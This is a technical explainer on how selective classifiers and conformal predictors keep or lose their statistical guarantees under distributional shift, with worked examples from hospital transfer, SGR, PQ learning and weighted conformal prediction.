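# Selective prediction and conformal prediction as guarantees under distributional shift

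## What the two methods promise when the data do not change

Selective prediction and conformal prediction both attach a statistical guarantee to a model's predictions. A selective classifier declines to answer when it is unsure, and the guarantee limits its error rate on the inputs it does answer. A conformal predictor returns a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Work on classifiers that may abstain goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. Both guarantees hold even if the model is poor and the data's distribution is unknown, but they require the data met in use to resemble the calibration data, the labelled examples from which the user sets a threshold. A distributional shift is a difference between the calibration data and the data met in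 use.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which intensive-care patients will die, sets the threshold on its own past patients and passes the model to a second hospital. Doctors there want a guarantee about their own patients, for instance that the prediction sets contain the true outcome for at least 90% of them, but the standard proofs give a guarantee about the first hospital's patients. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested how well coverage carries over by moving models between American hospitals in the eICU database of intensive-care records. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its 90% target in 63% of evaluations for predicting death, 78% for identifying medical conditions and 60% for predicting the remaining length of stay. Chance alone would put a fair share of measured rates slightly under 90%,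 so the worst shortfalls, about 30 points, are more informative than the number of misses.

A guarantee for the second hospital would have to specify which patients it covers, how they relate to the calibration patients, and whether the guaranteed rate is an average over patients or holds for each one.

### Selective classifiers

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). Here f is an ordinary classifier, and g is a rule that takes the same input x and gives 1 for "answer" or 0 for "abstain". Two quantities describe how the pair performs on data from a distribution P:

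answer rate: φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(f, g)

The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the classifier answers for 800 of 1,000 patients and gets 16 of those answers wrong, the answer rate is 80% and the selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. Answer rate and selective risk trade off against each other. A classifier that always abstains never errs, so a low selective risk means little without the answer rate.

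Both quantities are unknown in practice, because P is unknown. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore ask for a guarantee with two dials, a target risk r* and a small failure probability δ:

Pr{R(f, g) > r*} < δ

An algorithm uses a randomly drawn labelled sample to pick the abstention threshold. An unlucky sample can still produce a classifier that errs too often, but the probability of drawing one is less than δ.

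In selective prediction, "coverage" means the answer rate, but here the word has only its meaning in conformal prediction, the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, used a conformal predictor to test for cancer in 794 prostate biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as their training data. It gave a single correct label for 618 biopsies and a single wrong label for one. For the other 175 it abstained by returning both labels, which flagged them for human review. The coverage was 793/794 (99.9%), the answer rate was 619/794 (78%), and the selective risk was 1/619.

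### Split conformal prediction

The simplest conformal method works with any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it in four steps:

1. Fit a model f on one part of the labelled data.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each example in the other part, the calibration data. For numerical answers a common score is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|.
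3. Sort the n calibration scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k = (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Here 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is no greater than the threshold.

With nine calibration patients whose scores are 1 through 9 and a target of 80%, k = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 8, so the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 8. If the model predicts that a drug will lower someone's blood pressure by 20 mmHg, the interval runs from 12 to 28 mmHg.

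For an 80% target, the rule covers eight of the nine scores, or 89%, because it has to account for the new patient's score, a tenth whose rank among the others is unknown. With a 95% target, the rule gives k = 10, but there are only nine calibration scores. The threshold is then infinite and the interval is the whole number line, because nine examples are too few to support a 95% claim.

This interval has the same width for every patient, which is a poor fit if some are harder to predict than others. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that input gives intervals that are wider where the estimate is larger. In classification, the score can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to a label. The prediction set then contains every label with a high enough probability, which may be one label, several or none. The score affects how useful the sets are, but the coverage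 guarantee holds for any of these scores, even with a bad model.

### Why the rate holds

The proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, although they are not independent.

The model in the example is fixed before calibration starts, so if the nine calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, their ten scores are too. The new patient's score is computed with the true answer, which nobody knows yet. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten, so each rank has probability 1/10. The interval contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no greater than the eighth smallest calibration score. This happens when at most seven calibration scores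 lie below the new one, which puts it among the eight smallest of the ten, so the coverage is 8/10.

With n calibration scores, the same count gives k/(n + 1). *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) states the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

The 80% is a rate over repeated draws of all ten patients. Once the nine scores are in hand, the interval's real success rate is the share of future patients whose error is 8 or less, and that share could be well under 80%. For independent draws, Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, limits the bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the coverage is no lower than

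1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For an 80% target and δ = 10%, the guaranteed coverage is 44% with nine calibration examples and 77% with a thousand. As with the selective guarantee, the user can adjust both the target and δ.

The conformal procedure can also be read as a hypothesis test. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, pair each candidate answer with the new input, add the pair to the data, and test whether the enlarged data set could be exchangeable. The prediction set contains the candidates that the test does not reject. They also rederive a known result, that any method with guaranteed coverage for every exchangeable distribution must take this form. No distribution-free method can therefore keep the same guarantee without assuming exchangeability. If the data are not exchangeable, the theory does not limit how often the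 test rejects the true answer.

### An average rate and a rate for each patient

The rank argument proves a guarantee that holds on average over patients, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the prediction set. A patient would prefer the per-input version, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor whose 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25 but right often enough for older patients that the average is still 95%.

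Real data can come close to this. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care with a 90% target, calibrating and testing on different hospitals. One of their models had an overall coverage of 89.5%. Among the patients who died, the prediction set included death only 16.1% of the time. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so the misses could concentrate on them and hardly move the average. (These patients form a group by outcome, not by input, but an average hides both kinds of group equally well.)

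When there are only a few groups, the remedy is to give each its own threshold. Vovk proves that the promised rate then holds within every group, provided the data are exchangeable. However, the prediction sets can become less informative. When You and colleagues calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, the coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but the sets now listed both survival and death for 63.7% of patients.

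The remedy fails when it is applied to single inputs. Vovk proved, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in a 2014 paper, that if a method has per-input coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose probability is zero. When inputs are continuous measurements, such as exact blood pressure, every input has probability zero. The theorem does not apply to inputs with positive probability, because one can calibrate on past examples that match them exactly.

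The 2026 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues has a short proof, which starts with an input x₀ that has probability zero. The calibration data will almost surely contain no example of x₀, so they carry no information about the answers there. The guarantee must hold for any distribution of those answers, including an even spread over a range of length L. In that case, the set at x₀ must contain, on average, at least a share 1 − α of the range. Since L can be arbitrarily large, the set's expected length has no finite bound.

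In Vovk's version, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. Lei and Wasserman's argument put that probability at 1, which *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) identifies as a slip. A useless method that returns the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise has exact per-input coverage, so 1 is too strong. In classification the theorem is milder but still discouraging, since each label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α, even if it is implausible.

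A weaker goal than per-patient coverage is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Barber and colleagues show that this requires prediction sets essentially as large as those needed for 99.5% coverage on average. Useful per-patient guarantees need assumptions about how answers vary with inputs. For example, the textbook interval for linear regression provides such a guarantee only if the relation is linear and the noise is Gaussian.

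The theorem also matters for shift. With a per-input guarantee, the rate would hold for every kind of patient separately, so it would still hold after any change in how often each kind appears. A guarantee about the average can fail when those frequencies change.

### What can shift, and where the proof breaks

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, one hospital may admit older patients than another, but two people with identical measurements run the same risk at either hospital. Tuwani and Beam found that a classifier could usually identify which of two hospitals a patient came from, with an average score of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result shows that the inputs differ between the hospitals, but not whether the relation between input and answer is the same.

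The relation between inputs and answers can itself change, for example if one hospital treats a condition better, so that the same measurements go with a lower risk. A change in how common each answer is will usually alter this relation too. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that resampling a test set to change its mix of labels broke the coverage guarantee. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) calibrated five models on patients from an Indian hospital, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease, and tested them on patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had it. Coverage was between 21% and 25% against a target of 90%. The test is harsh and hard to interpret, because there were only 97 Boston patients, and seven of the 24 input features were missing and had to be filled in from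 the Indian data.

When a hospital installs a new version of a model, its existing threshold was computed from the old version's errors. You and colleagues note that the new scores require fresh calibration, even if the patients stay the same. Intervals based on the old threshold are too narrow if the new model is worse and wider than necessary if it is better.

Finally, any of these changes can build up over time. *The dashboard says “perfect”* audits systems that detect network intrusions, calibrating on one year's traffic and testing on another's. The target was again 90%, but coverage for the baseline model was between 14.5% and 38.0%.

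All of these invalidate the same step in the proof, the claim that the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. Suppose errors at the first hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The eighth smallest of nine calibration scores is then 8 on average, and 80% of new errors fall below this threshold, as promised. If errors at the second hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the threshold is still 8 on average, but only 8/20, or 40%, of new errors fall below it. The calibration data are unchanged, so they don't reveal the drop in coverage.

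The effect of a shift on coverage depends on how the scores change, and a large change in the inputs can be harmless if the model's errors stay the same size. In their 2019 paper, Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, where the size of the errors varies with the inputs. Ordinary split conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% on unshifted test data, which fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, found that coverage on validation data, which was between 83.6% and 99.9%, did not indicate coverage at test time, which ranged from 12% to 100%.

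Under covariate shift, one can reweight the calibration scores to match the new inputs, and under drift, keep correcting the threshold as true answers arrive. Selective classifiers have the same weakness as conformal sets because their selective risk is an expectation under P, the distribution of the labelled sample, and patients at the second hospital come from a different distribution. If more of them are of a kind that the model gets wrong with high confidence, the selective risk rises, while the answer rate may not change.

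## Classifiers that abstain

El-Yaniv and Wiener's abstention rule avoids this weakness. It starts with a fixed class of classifiers and keeps those that label every training example correctly. It then labels a new input only if all the remaining classifiers agree on the label.

Suppose each candidate classifier is a cutoff on a line and labels an input positive if the input is at or above the cutoff. The training data contain negatives up to 3 and positives from 5 upwards, so every cutoff above 3 and up to 5 fits the data. All of these cutoffs label 2 negative and 6 positive, but some label 4 negative and others label it positive. The rule therefore abstains between 3 and 5 and predicts a label everywhere else.

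### Why unanimous answers survive a shift

If the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to the class, then the true rule is among the rules that fit the training data. Wherever those rules all give the same answer, that answer is correct. This holds for any distribution of new inputs, so the answers stay correct under any covariate shift. The answer rate, however, can fall. If every patient at the second hospital falls between 3 and 5, the classifier answers for none of them.

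El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other rule that is certain to avoid errors can answer more often. Suppose another rule answers on an input where two surviving candidates disagree. One of those candidates contradicts the answer, and that candidate could be the true classifier, since it fits the training data.

For a finite class of |F| candidates and m training examples, they also show that with probability at least 1 − δ the answer rate is at least

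1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, that comes to 93%. Unlike the zero error rate, this figure holds only for inputs from the training distribution.

An infinite class may have no useful answer rate even without a shift. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider all straight lines as classifiers for data on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with one label per arc. For any finite training set and any unseen point on an arc, some line classifies the training set correctly but puts that point on the wrong side. The lines that fit the training data therefore disagree about every new input, and the answer rate is zero. They do guarantee an answer rate for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians.

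The assumption of noise-free labels is a more serious limitation. Suppose the true cutoff is 6, but someone has mislabelled the example at 5 as positive. The surviving cutoffs still lie between 3 and 5. All of them classify inputs between 5 and 6 as positive, so the rule mislabels those inputs instead of abstaining.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv give up certainty so that their method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), can work with noisy labels and any trained network. It needs a confidence score, which only has to rank inputs from less to more trustworthy. They mainly use the network's largest output probability. They also tried running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. The simpler score did better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network answered 60% of inputs,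 its error rate on them was 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with the alternative.

SGR then looks for a threshold on the confidence score by binary search:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold, and count the network's errors on the examples that reach it.
3. Turn that count into an upper bound on the selective risk.
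4. If the bound is below the target r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat for log₂ m steps, rounded up.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If n examples reach the threshold and the network gets k of them wrong, the bound is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true risk were b. If the true risk were higher than b, this probability would be less than δ′.

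The more thresholds a search tries, the more likely it is that a lucky sample will make one look safer than it is. SGR therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the steps of the search. By the union bound, the probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities, which is δ.

With 5,000 calibration examples, the search takes 13 steps. For δ = 0.001, each step gets δ′ = 0.001/13, or about 0.000077. Suppose 1,000 examples reach the threshold and the network labels all of them correctly. The equation then reduces to (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.000077, which gives an upper bound on the risk of b = 0.94%, even though the network made no errors on those examples.

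The 2017 experiments used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks are obsolete, but the results show how close the method comes to its target when the data distribution does not change.

| Task and network | Target risk | Selective risk on test images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.49% | 85% |
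| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96% |
| ImageNet, one guess, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 26% |
| ImageNet, one guess, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.74% | 49% |
| ImageNet, five guesses, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.89% | 59% |

Without abstention, the CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 6.5%. The test risk stayed below the target in all 38 settings across the paper's tasks and networks. These measured risks are better evidence than the bounds printed beside them. In the first row the printed bound is 0.99%, but the paper's own formula gives roughly 1.5% for about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images.

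### How a shift breaks the second guarantee

The unanimity rule protects each answer separately, whereas SGR controls an average over the accepted inputs, and that average depends on their mix. Suppose 90% of the accepted inputs are of a kind that the network gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and 10% are of a kind it gets wrong 5.5% of the time. The selective risk is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

If the mix at the second hospital is 40% and 60%, the risk becomes

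0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 3.5%

The network, the threshold and the error rate for each kind of patient are unchanged, and a hospital that monitors only how often the model abstains may see nothing wrong.

A shift can also disturb the ranking that abstention relies on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every input the model gets right before any it gets wrong. With that ideal ranking, a 90% accurate model could answer 90% of inputs without error. The paper tests real classifiers on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection data set whose test images come from a different hospital. The classifiers fell further below the ideal as the shift grew, so abstention was getting worse at picking out the inputs the model gets right. Part of that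 decline may reflect lower accuracy, since a model that makes more errors has more of them to rank wrongly.

Recalibrating confidence scores without changing their order can't change which inputs a model accepts at a given answer rate. On unshifted images, Rabanser and Papernot found that the most common correction, temperature scaling, made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the distance from the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging reorders the inputs.

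Results were more mixed in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026), which gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video and stated its confidence in its answer. When Ortiz repeated the questions with only six frames, the error rate without abstention rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, but the median stated confidence stayed at 0.9.

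Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. A selective guarantee, though, concerns the error rate among the answers. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.71, that rate was 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six, while the answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. With fewer frames, the model abstained more often and its answers were about as accurate, which is what a user would want. The counts are small (18 errors among 191 answers, then 15 among 161), so a rise of a few points in the true error rate could have gone unnoticed.

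A variant that based confidence on the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters supports Ortiz's conclusion more strongly. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

### PQ learning

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds for any shift in the inputs, even one that an adversary designs. Their learner receives labelled training examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the distribution Q that it will face in use. The second hospital would provide its patients' measurements but not their outcomes.

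The learner needs the unlabelled inputs because, without them, an adversary who finds one confident mistake can submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will be wrong every time. Many near-identical inputs in a region with little training data are suspicious, but the learner can detect this pattern only if it can examine the inputs together.

The definition assumes that the true rule f is the same under P and Q and belongs to a known class. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Two quantities measure its performance:

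wrong answers: err_Q = the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly

rejections: rej_P = the probability that an input from P lies outside S

A PQ learner guarantees that err_Q + rej_P ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P and Q are. It limits rejections under P because no learner could limit both errors and rejections under every Q. If the new inputs look nothing like the training data, the learner should reject them all.

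The Rejectron algorithm relaxes the unanimity rule. It trains a classifier h on the labelled data, then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible. If these disagreements make up more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, Rejectron rejects the whole region where the two classifiers differ and searches again; otherwise it stops.

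In the cutoff example, suppose h uses a cutoff of 4, ε is 1%, and 30% of the new inputs lie between 4 and 5 but only 0.5% between 3 and 4. A rival with a cutoff of 5 disagrees with h on 30% of the inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything from 4 to 5. The remaining rivals disagree with h on at most 0.5% of the inputs, which is below ε, so Rejectron answers on inputs between 3 and 4. The unanimity rule would abstain on those inputs too, because the training data don't determine their labels.

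In the proof, the true rule is itself a possible rival, so when the search stops, h disagrees with it on at most a share ε of the new inputs in the sample. Each round rejects more than that share, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and a region built in so few rounds is too simple to contain much of P yet miss every training example by luck.

For n labelled and n unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the wrong answers are at most 2ε* and the rejections at most ε*, where

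ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

The number d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For cutoffs on a line, d = 1. With 100,000 examples of each sort and δ = 5%, the formula limits wrong answers to 6.3% of new inputs and rejections to 3.2% of old ones, which is a weak guarantee for such a simple class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes four times as many examples, whereas in ordinary learning without shift it takes twice as many. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every class.

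Imperfect labels do more harm here than in ordinary learning. If the best rule in the class can err on a share η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rates of wrong answers and rejections are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

### What the bound says about the answers

PQ learning counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including those the classifier rejects. Dividing this share by the answer rate gives the selective risk. A 2% bound therefore allows about 2% of the answers to be wrong if the classifier answers nearly everything, but 20% if it answers only 10% of inputs.

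An answer rate that low is consistent with the theory. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate under Q is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If rej_P is 1% and the distance is 0.89, the classifier may reject up to 90% of new inputs.

A finer bound limits unnecessary rejections. Consider only the inputs that are at most Λ times as probable under Q as under P. The probability that a new input is one of these and gets rejected is at most Λ × rej_P. With rej_P at 1%, for example, rejections of inputs that have become at most three times as common make up no more than 3% of all new inputs. (Likelihood ratios can also certify abstention more directly, as the section on weighted conformal prediction explains.)

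Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals, and the rest of the second was eight misclassified images, each repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to one pixel. They first tried SelectiveNet, a 2019 network that learns to classify and abstain together and does not use unlabelled test inputs. On the set with capitals, it rejected 46% of the images and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the set with repeated mistakes, the reported error rate was 76.78%, which presumably refers to the repeated images alone, since the network rarely misclassified ordinary letters.

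The paper's own method had low error and rejected few ordinary letters on both sets. This method was a much simplified version of Rejectron. It trained a second model to tell training images from test images and rejected images that looked too much like test images. The theorems do not cover this simplified version, and thousands of near-copies are easy for it to detect.

### The cost of computing a guarantee

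Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. That task is NP-hard for many simple classes of classifiers, so there may be no practical way to obtain the guarantee.

A less demanding goal is to accept or reject the new data set as a whole. The second hospital would either get a classifier with a guaranteed error rate or be told not to use one. This model is called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is no easier than PQ learning, by showing how to turn any efficient TDS learner that works for all training distributions into an efficient PQ learner.

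The argument starts with a learner that accepts data from the old hospital and tends to reject data from the new one. If we replace the old patients in its test set with new ones, one at a time, the probability of acceptance must drop at some step by at least an amount proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of patients. At that position, the learner works as a weak detector of whether a single patient is old or new. The algorithm combines many such detectors to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only new patients, and uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the two groups are hard to tell apart. In regions with hardly any new patients, its answer makes little difference.

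Because of this equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory that researchers widely believe to be intractable. This is true even for halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary.

One way around the obstacle is to let the learner choose inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees the test data. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that does this. Such requests are feasible if an expert can label any image on request, but not if the label is whether a patient survived.

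The other way is to assume a well-behaved training distribution and leave the test distribution arbitrary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly finding and rejecting regions where test inputs are heavily over-represented, using the classifier's answers to guide the search. For rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, the running time is polynomial in the number of input features if the training distribution is log-concave, such as a Gaussian. This assumption would be hard to justify for hospital records, which mix yes-or-no entries with skewed measurements.

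### Learners that stop partway

When a system acts over many steps, one bad action also changes the inputs it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions. The learner gets full demonstrations from a training environment. From the new environment, it gets recordings that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

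The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations, along with a small group of other policies, called "validators", that also fit all the demonstrations. The system acts as long as every validator agrees with the chosen policy and stops at the first disagreement.

A small group of validators is enough, for a reason similar to the rank argument in conformal prediction. If K validators and one further policy are drawn independently from the same distribution, they are exchangeable, so the chance that the further policy is strictly the first to disagree is at most 1/(K + 1). An argument from game theory extends this to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own. The stopping rule will therefore usually act before the system departs from what the expert would have done.

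With n demonstrations and n recordings, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, measured relative to the largest possible cost of a run, shrink roughly as √(log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. These rates do not depend separately on the number of steps, whereas applying Rejectron at each step would multiply the data needed by the square of that number. The rates assume that the expert acts deterministically and follows one of the candidate policies. Goel and colleagues prove that if the expert's actions are partly random, the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ for a tolerance ε, instead of 1/ε².

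Stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance if a car gives up control mid-skid. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the system stops, and they measure harm over the whole journey. They bound the harm from leaving the expert in a bad position, but assume that an expert is there to take over.

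## Weighted conformal prediction

On unfamiliar inputs, a selective classifier can abstain, while a conformal predictor can return a wider prediction set. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to preserve a conformal predictor's coverage under covariate shift. Their method gives more weight to calibration examples of a kind that is more common in the new data than in the calibration data, much as pollsters give more weight to groups underrepresented among their respondents.

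### The weighted threshold

If calibration inputs have density p and new inputs have density q, the weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If 10% of the first hospital's patients and 30% of the second's are over 80, and the hospitals don't differ in any other way, patients over 80 have weight 3.

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores an equal share, 1/(n + 1), and reserves the last share for the new input, whose score is unknown. The weighted version gives calibration example i the share

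w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

where x is the new input. Its own share is w(x) divided by the same total. To find the threshold, sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the sum reaches 1 − α. If it never does, the threshold is infinite. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged, so only relative weights matter.

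With calibration scores of 1 to 9 and an 80% target, the unweighted interval was plus or minus 8. Now suppose patients with scores 1 to 6 have weight 0.5 each and those with scores 7 to 9 have weight 3 each, for a total of 12. A new patient of weight 2 raises the total to 14, so the calibration weights, added from the lowest score up, must reach at least 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The sum is 9 at a score of 8 and 12 at a score of 9, so the interval is plus or minus 9.

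A new patient of weight 6 raises the total weight to 18 and the required sum to 14.4. The nine calibration patients' weights sum to only 12, so the interval is infinite. The new patient's share of the total weight is 6/18, or 33%, which exceeds the permitted miss rate of 20%. In this example, any new patient with a weight above 3 gets an infinite interval.

### How the weights repair the proof

The unweighted proof relies on the new score being equally likely to hold any rank. Suppose we have the records of two patients, a and b, but don't know which is new. If b is new, the probability density of the pair is p(a)q(b), and if a is new, it is p(b)q(a). Dividing both by p(a)p(b) leaves w(b) and w(a), so the odds that b is the new patient are w(b) to w(a). With weights of 3 for b and 0.5 for a, b is the new patient with probability 3/3.5, or 86%.

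Both densities also contain the probability of each patient's outcome given their measurements. These factors cancel because the covariate-shift assumption makes them the same at both hospitals.

The same argument works for n + 1 patients. Given all the records but not their order, the probability that a particular record belongs to the new patient is its share of the total weight. The weighted threshold therefore covers the new score with probability at least 1 − α.

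Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this argument weighted exchangeability. It holds if the joint density of the examples factors as

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

where g gives the same value in any order. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every weight function equals 1. Under covariate shift, the function is 1 for each calibration example and the likelihood ratio for the new one.

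Unlike the unweighted guarantee, the weighted one has no general upper limit on coverage. A single example can hold a large share of the weight, so coverage can far exceed the target. Infinite intervals also count as correct, so a method can meet its target while giving a doctor little useful information.

Uneven weights also make the threshold less stable, because it depends mostly on a few examples. A common rule of thumb for this loss is the effective sample size:

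n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

For the nine patients it is 12² / 28.5, or about five.

### The wing-noise experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the 1,503 aircraft-wing records. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the records, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they resampled the test records with probabilities that depended on two of the five input variables.

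| Test data | Weights | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratios | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell test inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability π of being a test input, the input's estimated weight is proportional to π/(1 − π). This requires inputs from the new population but not their answers.

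Coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted method under shift than for the unweighted method without shift. The smaller effective sample size (n_eff) accounts for this, since an unweighted method calibrated on only n_eff records had nearly the same spread on unshifted data.

The test was favourable in several ways. It had only five input variables, and because the researchers created the shift by resampling according to the inputs, the relation between input and answer could not change. The logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the inputs, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest does not assume this linear form and still reached 91.0% coverage, but it sometimes gave much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it estimated π as exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers restricted its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

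Reserving a quarter of the records for calibration can leave too little data for training when records are scarce. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) instead trains one model for each example, leaving that example out, and weights the errors on the omitted examples. Its coverage guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α, so intervals built for 90% coverage are guaranteed only 80%. The method can also start from a tolerance, such as a radiation dose within 10% of the best one, and bound the probability that a prediction falls outside it.

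### Wrong weights and missing inputs

The guarantee assumes the true weights, which are rarely available. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) shows that guaranteed coverage falls by no more than the average relative error of the estimated weights over the new inputs. If the estimates are off by 15% on average, a 90% guarantee becomes 75%. A hospital can't compute this bound because it depends on the true weights.

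The paper also suggests using the effective sample size as a warning sign. A low value shows that a few examples dominate, but a high value does not rule out a problem, because a classifier that fails to detect the shift gives every example nearly the same weight, which makes the effective sample size close to n.

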